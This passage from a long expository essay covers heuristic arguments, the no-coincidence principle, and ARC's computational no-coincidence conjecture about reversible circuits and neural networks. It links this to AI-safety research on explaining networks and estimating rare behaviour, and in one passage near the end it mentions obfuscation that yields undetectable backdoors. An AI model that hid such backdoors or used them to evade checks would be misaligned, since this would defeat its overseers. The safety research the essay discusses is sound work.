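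Gowers defends the belief that π is normal with a two-step argument. First, he argues that if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias. This step rests on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Second, almost all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that showed up clearly within the first million digits, and people have computed 62.8 trillion digits without finding one.

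He bases the principle on experience. For example, e raised to the power π√163 is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is within 10⁻¹² of a whole number. Number theory explains why, by giving a series for this quantity whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640320³ and 744 and whose other terms are all extremely small.

A reason in this sense need not be a proof. Gowers thinks that when mathematicians call a statement probable, they are judging whether certain arguments exist, and that these arguments may not be rigorous. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives Chebyshev's bias as an example. Every prime above 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. In the long run the two kinds are equally common, but among the primes up to a given number, there are usually more with remainder 3. Up to 100, for instance, 13 primes have remainder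 3 and 11 have remainder 1.

Mathematicians understand why this bias occurs. The count that tends to balance includes the squares of primes, each with a weight of one half. The square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so if the total balances, the primes alone must lean towards remainder 3. But mathematicians can prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about how the primes are distributed.

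Some statements of this kind may have no proof. John Conway (2013), in *On unsettleable arithmetical problems*, called a statement "probvious" if it has a convincing heuristic argument. In one of his examples, a whole number is repeatedly multiplied by 3/2 if it is even, or multiplied by 3/4 and rounded to the nearest whole number if it is odd. Starting from 8 gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. If odd and even numbers turn up equally often, two steps multiply the number by 9/8 on average, so the sequence should grow forever. Conway suspected that nobody will ever prove that it does.

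### Counting twin primes

The argument about Conway's game assumes that each new number is odd or even by chance, because nobody has noticed a pattern. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, treated this step as the core of a large class of heuristic arguments. When nothing is known about how two events are related, these arguments multiply their probabilities as if the events were independent, and the result is revised if someone later points out a relation. The mathematician Terence Tao had described the same rule in 2012.

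The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose we want to estimate how many there are below one million. By the prime number theorem, a random number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For one million, this is 1/13.8, or about 7%. If whether n is prime were unrelated to whether n + 2 is prime, both would be prime with probability about 1/190.9, which gives about 5,239 pairs.

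But the two events are related, because n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even. Both are odd half the time, rather than the quarter that independence would give, so the estimate should double. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Of any three consecutive values of n, one is a multiple of 3 and another makes n + 2 a multiple of 3. Neither number is a multiple of 3 for the remaining third of values, compared with 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 under independence. Each larger prime makes a smaller correction of the same kind.

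| Prime considered | Chance that it divides neither number, if unrelated | Actual chance | Correction | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 5,239 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | × 2 | 10,478 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | × 3/4 | 7,859 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | × 15/16 | 7,368 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | × 35/36 | 7,163 |
| All primes | | | × 1.32 in total | 6,917 |

The true count is 8,169, so the naive estimate is 36% too low and the corrected one 15% too low. The remaining gap arises because the formula applies the density of primes near one million to every number below it, although primes are more common among smaller numbers. It does not come from another relation between n and n + 2. Adding up 1/(ln n)² over all n from 2 to one million gives about 6,250 pairs, and multiplying by the same correction of 1.32 gives about 8,250, which is 1% above the true count.

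An estimate like this can be wrong because the primes happen to fall a little more or less densely than expected, which matters mostly over short ranges. It can also be off by any amount if someone has overlooked a relation. For example, the same reasoning predicts 5,239 pairs of consecutive numbers below one million that are both prime. There is exactly one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The method also gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs, because its probabilities account for chance variation in the primes but not for the possibility of an overlooked relation.

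Christiano and colleagues describe a case where the missing relation was much harder to find. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions, about three of them with numbers up to a million, but there are none. A centuries-old formula turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either.

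They think such reversals are unusual. The same method predicts that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has rare solutions, although Euler conjectured in 1769 that it has none. Mathematicians found some in 1988. The smallest is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this type for more than 75% of the conjectures. The estimate doesn't measure how often such arguments are right. The researchers warn that without a formal standard they can't control for their own bias or tell how easily someone could argue for a false conclusion.

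### The search for an estimator

Mathematicians already have a formal standard for proofs in the proof verifier, a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and checks whether the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues wanted a counterpart for heuristic arguments. A heuristic estimator, G, takes an expression X with a definite numerical value and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, where π now stands for a piece of text and not for the number. It returns a best guess of X's value, written G(X | π₁, …, πₙ). Unlike a verifier, which needs a proof to check, an estimator always gives a number, even with no arguments, and revises it as arguments come in.

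The estimator has to give the arguments the right weight, including when they conflict, but it does not have to generate them. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties it should have.

- Constants: the estimate of a fixed number c is c.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY) = a·G(X) + b·G(Y), given the same arguments.
- Respect for proofs: anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
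- Invariance: repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- Independence of irrelevant arguments: an argument that has no bearing on X does not change the estimate of X.
- Presumption of independence: G(XY) = G(X)·G(Y), unless some argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related.

The first four are exact once someone has chosen a proof system. The last two are informal because "irrelevant" and "reason" have no definition. The specification therefore still relies on "reason", which Gowers left undefined.

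Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. One candidate estimates a quantity as the midpoint between its best proven upper and lower bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but are so hard to compute that nobody can prove anything more about them. The candidate then assigns ½ to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products is 1 and the others are 0, so they add up to 1. But the four estimates add up to 2, which violates linearity.

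Another candidate estimates how often a Boolean circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. It goes gate by gate and treats each gate's inputs as independent. For a circuit that computes "x and not x", it multiplies ½ by ½ and gives 25%, although the output is always 0. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, two gates share an input, and the method gives 30/64 when the true value is 16/64. It also cannot use an argument that points out the shared input. A more elaborate method, cumulant propagation, can use advice about which correlations to track, but it often produces probabilities below 0 or above 1.

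Number theorists have a partial substitute in random models. In the best-known one, which Harald Cramér proposed in 1936, each number n is prime with probability 1/ln n, independently of the rest. But number theorists decide case by case when to trust the model, and they have to add corrections such as the factor of 1.32. If people could impose any proved property of the primes and treat everything else as random, they could reach any conclusion they liked by choosing which property to impose.

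To judge a proposed estimator, Christiano and colleagues suggested collecting informal arguments so convincing that experts would be astonished by any large revision. Each argument should have a formal version that leads the estimator to the expected value, and the estimate should stay close to that value even if an adversary adds misleading arguments. A programmer could pass any fixed list of cases by hard-coding the answers, so they planned to keep a large set of test cases private.

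This makes success partly measurable. Anyone can run an estimator on a formalized argument, but no finite number of runs could cover every set of misleading arguments. People also have to choose the test cases, using the same expert judgement that the estimator is supposed to replace.

Researchers cannot require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimator starts by guessing 0 for their sum. A proof that A = 1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the correct proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which true facts to reveal can usually mislead even an ideal estimator.

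### Errors that nobody could predict

If arguments can make a good estimator worse, we need another way to tell good estimators from bad ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Similarly, a person who knows that the next argument will raise their estimate should raise it now.

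The running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each of the 20 digits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its expected value is 4.5 and the estimate of the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After proofs of all 20 digits, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. But before any of the proofs are seen, the expected change in the estimate should be zero.

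They wrote this down as a property called iterated estimation. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of it, then

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

In words, the estimator's guess about what it would say after seeing more arguments should equal what it says now. A companion property, error orthogonality, uses a second quantity X and any two parts Π₁ and Π₂ of Π:

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0.

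If this failed, the estimate of X would contain information about the error in the estimate of Y, so adding some multiple of the estimate of X to the estimate of Y would improve it.

Both conditions are equations, unlike the two informal properties from 2022. However, a programmer can cheat to satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that makes the estimator recognise any expression of the form G(Y | Π) and return G(Y | Π′) without reasoning about anything. Without such a rule, it is hard to work out what a complicated program would estimate about its own output.

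Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a condition that does not depend on the estimator's estimates of its own errors. They fix a probability distribution over expressions Y and choose a predictor X, a simple quantity that might be related to the errors. An estimator f is X-accurate if the average of (Y − f(Y))·X over the distribution is zero. For instance, if X is always 1, the errors must average to zero.

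This condition is objective, but meeting it can take a lot of computation. Researchers studied the average product of several random numbers that follow a joint normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Computing an accurate linear estimator for this problem is #P-hard even for a small and simple collection of predictors, which means it is at least as hard as counting how many inputs make a logical formula true. The researchers conjecture that every accurate estimator for this problem is infeasible to compute. Approximately accurate estimates are feasible under some assumptions about the predictors, but the general case is open.

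The 2024 work turned part of an intuition into checkable conditions, but did not find an estimator that fits the intuition. It also introduced the choice of a distribution of expressions, because an estimator may be accurate over one distribution and badly biased over another.

### Objections to the principle

Readers of ARC's post on the no-coincidence principle objected to the informal version before they got to the formal one. One asked whether it was just the problem of induction. People assume that the laws of physics won't change on some date in 2143, and their only grounds are that the laws haven't changed so far.

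Induction and Gowers's principle can lead to different conclusions. Suppose 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s. Induction would lead us to expect the surplus to continue, while Gowers's principle would lead us to expect a reason for it, which might show that the surplus stops. This happened with e^(π√163), where the run of twelve 9s after the decimal point had a reason and the thirteenth digit was a 2. If the surplus of 3s continued forever for no reason, induction would have given the right prediction and Gowers's principle would be false.

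A more serious objection starts from Gödel's speed-up theorem. For any system of axioms, some provable statements have only extremely long proofs, although a stronger system can prove them briefly. Some mathematical patterns also hold for a very long time and then break. Given both facts, the critic thought it would be an enormous coincidence if every long-lasting pattern had a manageable explanation.

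In *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, DeDeo (2024) makes a related argument from complexity theory. A tautology is a logical formula that is true whatever values its variables take. If NP ≠ coNP, as most complexity theorists believe, then in every proof system some tautologies have no short proofs, and the number of these tautologies grows exponentially with the length of the formula. DeDeo considers a weaker version of Gowers's principle, in which every outrageous coincidence has a reasonably efficient proof. He finds it strange that mathematicians keep encountering truths with short proofs when so many truths have none.

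Jacob Hilton of ARC replied to the critic that a heuristic argument can count as a reason. DeDeo considers this idea but sees a drawback, which is that a mathematician gains little from believing a lemma she can't prove. This drawback doesn't affect ARC, because it wants good estimates and doesn't need to build proofs on them. The critic answered Hilton that any exact system of heuristic arguments would have its own limits and so leave some apparent coincidences unexplained.

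The critic is probably right that every such system has limits. But a truth beyond those limits is a counterexample only if it is also wildly improbable, and many candidates are not. For example, Conway's sequence may grow forever without there being a proof that it does, but one would expect it to grow. Neither the critic nor DeDeo gives a clear case of a statement that is both outrageous and unexplained.

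DeDeo does suggest one possible case. For every n that anyone has checked directly, there are fewer primes up to n than the standard estimate li(n). J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often. DeDeo puts the first reversal somewhere below e^(e^(e^79)) and argues that its particular value is a great coincidence with no known reason. That bound dates from 1933, and mathematicians have since located a reversal near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. More importantly, the delay has a good heuristic reason, the same one that explains Chebyshev's bias. The estimate li(n) approximates a count that also includes prime squares at half weight, so the number of primes alone usually falls short of it.

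The exact location of the reversal is not a coincidence in Gowers's sense either. He counts an event as a miracle only if it is very unlikely and simple to describe. The six digits of π that begin at the 20th decimal place are 626433. The chance of getting those digits was one in a million, but nobody asks for an explanation, although they might if the digits were 000000.

The last objection draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that for many simple programs, the quickest way to learn what they do is to run them. The same critic argued that most mathematical truths are like this. If an arbitrary cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, stops after exactly 100 steps, the only explanation is that someone ran it and it stopped. On this view, the principle seems reliable because mathematicians choose to study beautiful things.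 DeDeo similarly worries that if mathematicians use the principle to decide what to work on, they may avoid the truths that violate it.

Hilton answered that "outrageous" has to be measured against how much selection went into the statement. Suppose a list has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, so that picking one out takes 10 bits, and each has a 1% chance of being true. About ten of them will be true, and none of those needs a reason. The principle applies only to a coincidence that can be specified in n bits and has a probability far below 2⁻ⁿ. An automaton that stops after 100 steps does not qualify, because there are so many automata that some are bound to stop then.

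Gowers gives the borderline example of six consecutive 9s within the first 800 digits of π. The chance of such a run at any given place is one in a million, which is about 20 bits of surprise. But it takes nearly 10 bits to say where the run begins, and about 3 more to say which digit repeats. That leaves 7 bits, or odds of roughly 1 in 100. Gowers calls the run surprising, but not surprising enough to need an explanation.

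Hilton's measure answers the objection about automata better than the one about Gödel, because it does not show that outrageous coincidences always have reasons. It also depends on the language used to describe the event. A phrase that is short in one language may be long in another, and Gowers admits that he has no watertight account of what makes a description simple. The choice of language can decide a close case, but it matters little if the odds are one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and the description takes a line.

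### From π to neural networks

A trained neural network has a much lower loss than a network with random parameters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) regards this as a surprising fact about a mathematical object, and infers from Gowers's principle that something in the network's structure explains it. The explanation need not make sense to people. ARC wants to use it as input to algorithms that carry out exactly specified safety tasks, such as estimating the risk of very rare behavior, and it doubts that humans will be able to understand all the structures that matter for safety.

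Hilton's own measure makes this inference less direct, because training is a form of selection. Suppose a network with 1,000 parameters, each 0 or 1, reproduces a list of 500 coin flips. A random network would do this with probability about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, which looks outrageous. But the parameters have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so a search through them should find many that match by luck. The principle gives no reason to expect a deeper explanation of such a network. It applies more strongly when a network succeeds on far more data than its parameters could have memorised.

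ARC found that some researchers share its intuition that such explanations exist while others do not, and that the claim is too informal to argue about easily. It therefore wrote a version about Boolean circuits, using a property so improbable that chance alone should not produce it in any circuit of practical size. ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in the sense it needs, and look for another research direction, if that version proved false.

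## The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC worked out its statement about circuits in 2023, and its researcher Eric Neyman published it in 2025 as the computational no-coincidence conjecture. Circuits are simple to define, yet many mathematical claims, including Goldbach's conjecture, can be rewritten as claims about what certain circuits output.

### The statement

A circuit is reversible if none of its gates loses information. An AND gate is not reversible, because three different pairs of inputs give the output 0. A Toffoli gate takes three bits and outputs three, leaving the first two unchanged and flipping the third if the first two are both 1. It is reversible, because applying it twice restores the original bits. A circuit made of reversible gates has as many output bits as input bits, and each possible output string comes from exactly one input string, so the circuit permutes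 the possible strings.

ARC considers reversible circuits with 3n wires. A circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

A verifier V is a program that receives the description of a circuit together with an advice string π, which is extra text about the circuit, and then accepts or rejects. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier V such that:

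1. for every reversible circuit C with property P, some advice string of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
2. for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The conjecture requires only that the advice exist, not that anyone can find it efficiently. ARC suspects that advice not much longer than the circuit's description would be enough.

ARC also defines what it means by a "random" circuit. The circuit has n² layers of n gates. In each layer, the 3n wires are assigned to the gates at random, three to a gate, and each gate is chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. ARC doubts that these details matter much if the circuit is deep enough to mix its inputs well, but the choice of gates can matter. As one reader pointed out, a circuit made only of Toffoli gates always maps the all-zeros input to the all-zeros output,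 so it cannot have property P. The conjecture restricted to such circuits would be trivially true, because a verifier that rejects everything would satisfy it.

### How unlikely the property is

When n = 10, the circuit has 30 wires, and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of their outputs ends in ten zeros with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so we should expect about 1,024 violations of P. The probability of no violations is about (1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. For general n, the same calculation gives e^(−2ⁿ).

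Some circuits have the property anyway. The simplest example flips every bit, using 30 NOT gates side by side. Every input that ends in ten zeros then gives an output that ends in ten ones, which is clear without running a million inputs.

A circuit can satisfy P with much less structure. Suppose one of the last ten input bits passes through the circuit, changed only by an odd number of flips, and comes out in one of the last ten positions. That bit starts as 0 and ends as 1, so the output can't end in ten zeros. An advice string could list the wires along the route, and a verifier could check the gates one by one. A random gate of ARC's kind passes a given bit on, flipped or not, with probability 3/35. With 100 layers, roughly 1 random circuit in 10¹⁰⁶ has such a route, which is far more common than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. The conjecture is that a single verifier can handle this and every other reason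 a circuit might satisfy P.

There must also be no circuits that satisfy P by luck alone, which depends on how many circuits there are. For n = 10, there are about 10⁶⁴⁰⁰ ways to build a circuit by ARC's recipe, so a huge number should satisfy P by chance even at odds of 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. For n = 20, there are about 10⁵⁶⁰⁰⁰ circuits, but the odds are 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰, so we should expect none to satisfy P by chance.

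Adding gates without adding wires increases the number of circuits, so eventually some satisfy P by chance again. This doesn't undermine the conjecture, because it happens only when the number of gates gets close to 2ⁿ. For a circuit that large, trying all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs takes time polynomial in the circuit's size, so the verifier can check P directly. It can do the same for every n up to some fixed limit, which covers cases like n = 10.

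### An accepted circuit may lack the property

An advice string that V accepts is weaker than a proof. ARC illustrates this with a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. For n = 10, an input that ends in ten zeros has 1,024 settings of its middle ten bits, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. On average, one setting does this, and the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%.

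So about 37% of these circuits have property P, apparently only by chance. The verifier V must accept all of them. The only relevant fact the advice can provide is that the first ten wires are untouched, so V has to treat this as a sufficient reason to accept, and it will then accept the other 63% too. This is compatible with the second condition, because hardly any random circuit leaves ten wires untouched.

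V therefore resembles the heuristic estimator that Christiano and colleagues looked for in 2022, but its task is easier. It only has to recognise when a circuit has some structure that could explain P, without estimating a probability or weighing conflicting arguments.

### Discarded drafts

ARC's first setting was triangle counting. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that join some of them. In this setting, the graph has three groups of n vertices, and an edge joins each pair from different groups with probability about 1/√n. With n = 10,000, the graph has about 3 million edges and, on average, 1 million triangles, and the number of triangles typically varies by about 2,000. ARC regarded a graph as an outrageous coincidence if its number of triangles was at least of the order of n^(1.75 + ε), where ε is any fixed positive number. For n = 10,000, that means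 more than about 10 million triangles.

The no-coincidence statement for this setting has been proved. It says that some verifier, running in time proportional to the size of the graph, can distinguish these graphs from random ones with the help of advice. Every sufficiently large graph with that many triangles has a piece of advice that makes the verifier accept, while the probability that a random graph has any such advice tends to zero. The tight time limit is essential because a verifier allowed polynomial time could count the triangles.

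One proof of the proposition uses linear algebra. If a graph has such a large surplus of triangles, either it has too many two-step paths, which the verifier can count quickly, or some weighting of its vertices reveals a pattern of connections too strong for chance. The advice supplies the weights, and the verifier checks them in one pass through the edges.

Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents, which are calculated from a table of numbers and are very hard to compute exactly. ARC concluded that the statement was true in these settings for the relatively uninteresting reason that they were not rich enough to contain difficult cases.

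Alek Westover reached a similar view of triangles in his informal notes, *refuting NCP*. He described an algorithm that, without advice, flags any graph in which some vertex has far too many edges, and otherwise counts the triangles by checking each vertex's pairs of neighbours. It takes slightly longer than ARC's time limit allows. He then decided that triangles were the wrong problem for finding a hard case, because advice can show that a graph has many triangles by listing them. Property P is a claim that something never happens, so advice has no examples to list.

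ARC then considered circuits with n inputs and one output, and took the surprising property to be that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. In this case, the verifier can run the circuit on 20 random inputs and accept if every output is 1. A random function would pass this test about once in a million tries, so the verifier meets both conditions, even though the test doesn't explain why the circuit behaves as it does.

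To prevent this, ARC considered circuits with 2n inputs and n outputs that never output all zeros. If n is 100, a random function outputs all zeros about once in 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, so sampling can't distinguish a circuit that never does so from one that does so that rarely.

Both drafts about ordinary circuits also had the problem that random circuits don't behave like random functions. Ordinary gates lose information, and after enough layers most random circuits give the same output for every input. A circuit that always outputs 1, or never outputs all zeros, is therefore unremarkable. Reversible gates preserve information, so deep circuits built from them can't collapse to a constant output. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can distinguish random reversible circuits of modest depth from random permutations.

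ARC says it is not committed to the current wording and would revise the statement if someone found a clever sampling-based verifier for this version too.

### NP, coNP and the 99%

The conjecture is a weakened form of a statement that most complexity theorists believe is false. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast program can check. coNP is the same, but with "no" in place of "yes". The question "does C have property P?" is in coNP because an input that ends in n zeros, and whose output does too, is a certificate for "no".

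It is also one of the hardest questions in coNP. To show this, ARC starts with any ordinary circuit D that has n inputs and one output, and builds a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The new circuit leaves everything alone if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. If D outputs 1 for some x, then setting z to all zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros, so P is false. If D never outputs 1, then z always flips and P is true. A method for certifying P would therefore also certify that D never outputs 1, which is a standard hardest question in coNP. (ARC's footnote has the final equivalence the wrong way round, but the construction supports its conclusion.)

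Suppose the verifier had to reject every circuit that lacks P, instead of 99% of random circuits. The advice strings would then be exact certificates for a coNP-complete problem, which would imply NP = coNP. Like most theorists, ARC's researchers don't believe that NP = coNP, so their conjecture depends on letting the verifier accept up to 1% of random circuits, including some that lack P.

Hilton explained the difference using random strings of bits. In 99% of very long random strings, the share of zeros is between 49.9% and 50.1%, but this is not true of all strings. Similarly, a verifier that only has to reject 99% of random circuits can accept anything that looks unusual. It might begin by counting the types of gate and accept if the proportions are far from what chance would give. A verifier that had to be right every time would need to determine whether the unusual feature leads to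 P.

Some readers still found the number 99 arbitrary. One expected the conjecture to say that for every ε > 0, a verifier can reject a fraction 1 − ε of random circuits. Neyman replied that this version is probably also true if the running time or the length of the advice may depend on ε, perhaps exponentially on 1/ε. He suspected that the verifier could reject all but an exponentially small fraction of random circuits. He called 99% "a kind-of lazy way" to avoid these details while still making a bold claim that many theoretical computer scientists think is false.

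Another reader noticed that the second condition covers all random circuits, including those with property P, which V must accept. Hilton said this makes no difference if the fraction with P tends to zero, which he considers very likely. If the fraction did not tend to zero, P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

### Reducing the verifier's errors

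In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, De Bona (2025) tried to show that a 99% verifier would automatically give a better one. A circuit is a false alarm if it lacks P but some advice makes the verifier accept it. The construction has four steps.

1. Start with a verifier V₀ whose false alarms make up at most 1% of the circuits that lack P.
2. Note that anyone can demonstrate a false alarm by giving the advice that V₀ accepts and an input that violates P. The question "is C a false alarm?" is therefore in NP.
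3. Every question in NP translates into the question of whether some circuit lacks P. So there is a fast translation f, from circuits to circuits, such that f(C) lacks P exactly when C is a false alarm.
4. Build a new verifier V₁ that accepts C only if it receives advice that satisfies V₀ about C and further advice that satisfies V₀ about f(C).

If C has property P, it isn't a false alarm, so f(C) also has P and both pieces of advice exist. V₁ therefore still accepts C. If C is a false alarm, f(C) lacks P, and V₁ avoids the error whenever V₀ rejects f(C).

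De Bona needs an extra assumption, Reduction-Regularity, to guarantee that this happens often enough. Under this assumption, one can always choose the translation so that the old verifier rejects at least some fixed fraction δ of these translated circuits. Each round then multiplies the rate of false alarms by at most 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1, 88 rounds are enough to reduce the rate from 1% to less than one in a million.

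If the translation squares the size of a circuit, each round doubles the exponent in the running-time bound, so 88 rounds multiply that exponent by about 3 × 10²⁶. The verifier still runs in polynomial time for any fixed error rate, but De Bona's bounds grow exponentially in 1/ε.

The assumption could fail because false alarms are not typical circuits. They all have some structure that caused V₀ to err, and the translation might preserve it. De Bona suggests translating through an unrelated problem about logical formulas, which would probably remove that structure. He finds the assumption reasonable, but is inclined to think the conjecture itself is false.

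The result didn't change minds at ARC. Hilton already found the amplified version plausible, and saw no particular reason to believe the assumption. Neyman considered a stronger assumption, under which the cost would grow only in proportion to log(1/ε). Since there are at most 2ᴿ circuits with descriptions of R bits, one could choose ε small enough to eliminate false alarms while keeping the cost polynomial in R. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, and he thought it unlikely that anyone could show this easily.

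### A version for neural networks

Reversible circuits are very different from the networks that ARC wants to explain. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for random neural networks that behave like random functions and could replace the circuits.

Each layer of their networks computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then applies a fixed function σ, called the activation function. The weights are random draws from a normal distribution, scaled so that the values neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. If two inputs have correlation k at one layer, then in a very wide network their correlation at the next layer is

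(a₀² + a₁²·k + 2!·a₂²·k² + 3!·a₃²·k³ + …) / E[σ(z)²],

where z is a standard normal variable and the numbers a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on depend only on σ. The first of them, a₀, is the average of σ(z). If it isn't zero, even two completely uncorrelated inputs become correlated after one layer.

Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, when no input is a multiple of another, the correlation between different inputs shrinks exponentially with depth if and only if σ is nonlinear and has an average of zero. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve, meets this condition because it is symmetric about zero. The popular function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, fails it because its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, but subtracting that constant makes it meet the condition. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, their correlations after the next three layers are 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 with ReLU, and 0.43,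 0.36 and 0.29 with the shifted version.

Deep ReLU networks give nearly the same output for every input, which is the fault that ruled out ordinary circuits, so Dunbar and Aaronson state their conjecture for tanh networks. Each network has n inputs, n outputs, layers of width n and depth proportional to log n, and each input is +1 or −1. The surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ possible input strings makes all the outputs negative. As before, the conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier accepts every network with this property when given suitable advice, but that for 99% of random networks, no advice makes it accept. Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true.

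This form of the conjecture has a counting problem. A given input makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and there are 2ⁿ inputs, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs are as independent as the theorem is meant to ensure, about 37% of random networks have no such input and so have the property by chance, just like the circuits with n untouched wires. A verifier can't accept all of these networks and also reject 99% of random networks.

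Requiring only the first half of the outputs to be negative fixes the problem. The expected number of violations is then 2^(n/2), and the chance of none is again tiny on the usual estimate. That estimate would still have less support than the one for circuits. For reversible circuits of polynomial size, Gay and colleagues prove that the dependence between outputs is exponentially small. For networks, Dunbar and Aaronson establish only polynomially small dependence, using an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width, and they say that an exponentially small value may require exponentially wide networks.

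### What would settle the conjecture

ARC's statement is precise once someone fixes the distribution of random circuits. Precision is the only one of the five senses of "checkable" that it clearly satisfies.

No single circuit can refute the conjecture. If a verifier misses one circuit that has property P, its designer can add that circuit to a list of exceptions. A counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits on which every possible verifier fails.

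One reader argued that nobody could prove that a given family does this. The proof would have to show that every circuit in the family has property P. Because it has a fixed, finite length, it could serve, with small changes, as the advice string for any circuit in the family, and a verifier that checks proofs would accept every one of those circuits. Neyman agreed for constructive proofs, but noted that somebody could still show that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying the circuit.

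For the same reason, obfuscation, which produced undetectable backdoors, doesn't produce an easy counterexample here. Suppose someone takes a circuit that provably has P and rewrites it so that no efficient algorithm can find its structure. The advice string can contain the original circuit, the proof, and the random choices used in the rewriting. The verifier then repeats the rewriting and compares the result with the circuit it was given.

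An unconditional refutation would also be a historic result. If NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists and the conjecture is true, provided that ARC's property P is as rare as everyone expects. Disproving the conjecture would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP (where P is the class of questions that fast programs can answer). De Bona concluded that the conjecture must be hard to disprove even if it is false. Theorists might do better by trying to disprove it under the assumption that NP ≠ coNP, or under a stronger hardness assumption. Christiano and colleagues took this approach for backdoors.

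ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, meaning that they neither prove nor refute it. A proof would have to rule out unstructured circuits that have property P by chance, and ARC doubts that this is possible, even if such a coincidence is implausible. But ARC thinks someone could find a specific verifier that probably works. Other people could then search for circuits with property P that this verifier fails to accept, much as a breaker searches for failure stories, except that each failure would be a mathematical fact.

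Nobody can run that test without a candidate verifier, so the available evidence is indirect. A reader asked why a circuit drawn at random from those with property P should have a short explanation. Neyman answered that when ARC tried this with small reversible circuits, the reason for P was immediately evident on inspection. He acknowledged that larger circuits might be different, and that ARC's belief about them rests mostly on Gowers's intuition.

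This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. By the estimates above for n = 10 and 100 layers, there are more than 10³³⁰ times as many circuits in which a single flipped bit travels through to the end as circuits that have property P by chance. A random sample would therefore almost certainly contain only circuits with obvious structure of this kind, even if many others had no explanation at all. The conjecture covers every circuit with property P, and the ones that sampling would miss matter most.

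Westover looked for counterexamples. His first candidates were collections of circuits and logical formulas in which some property was merely rare. He withdrew them when he learned that the property had to be too improbable for chance to produce anywhere in the collection. He thought the principle should hold for many "squishy" systems for "dumb reasons" but not in general. Neither he nor De Bona has refuted the conjecture, and Dunbar and Aaronson changed its setting without trying to prove or refute it.

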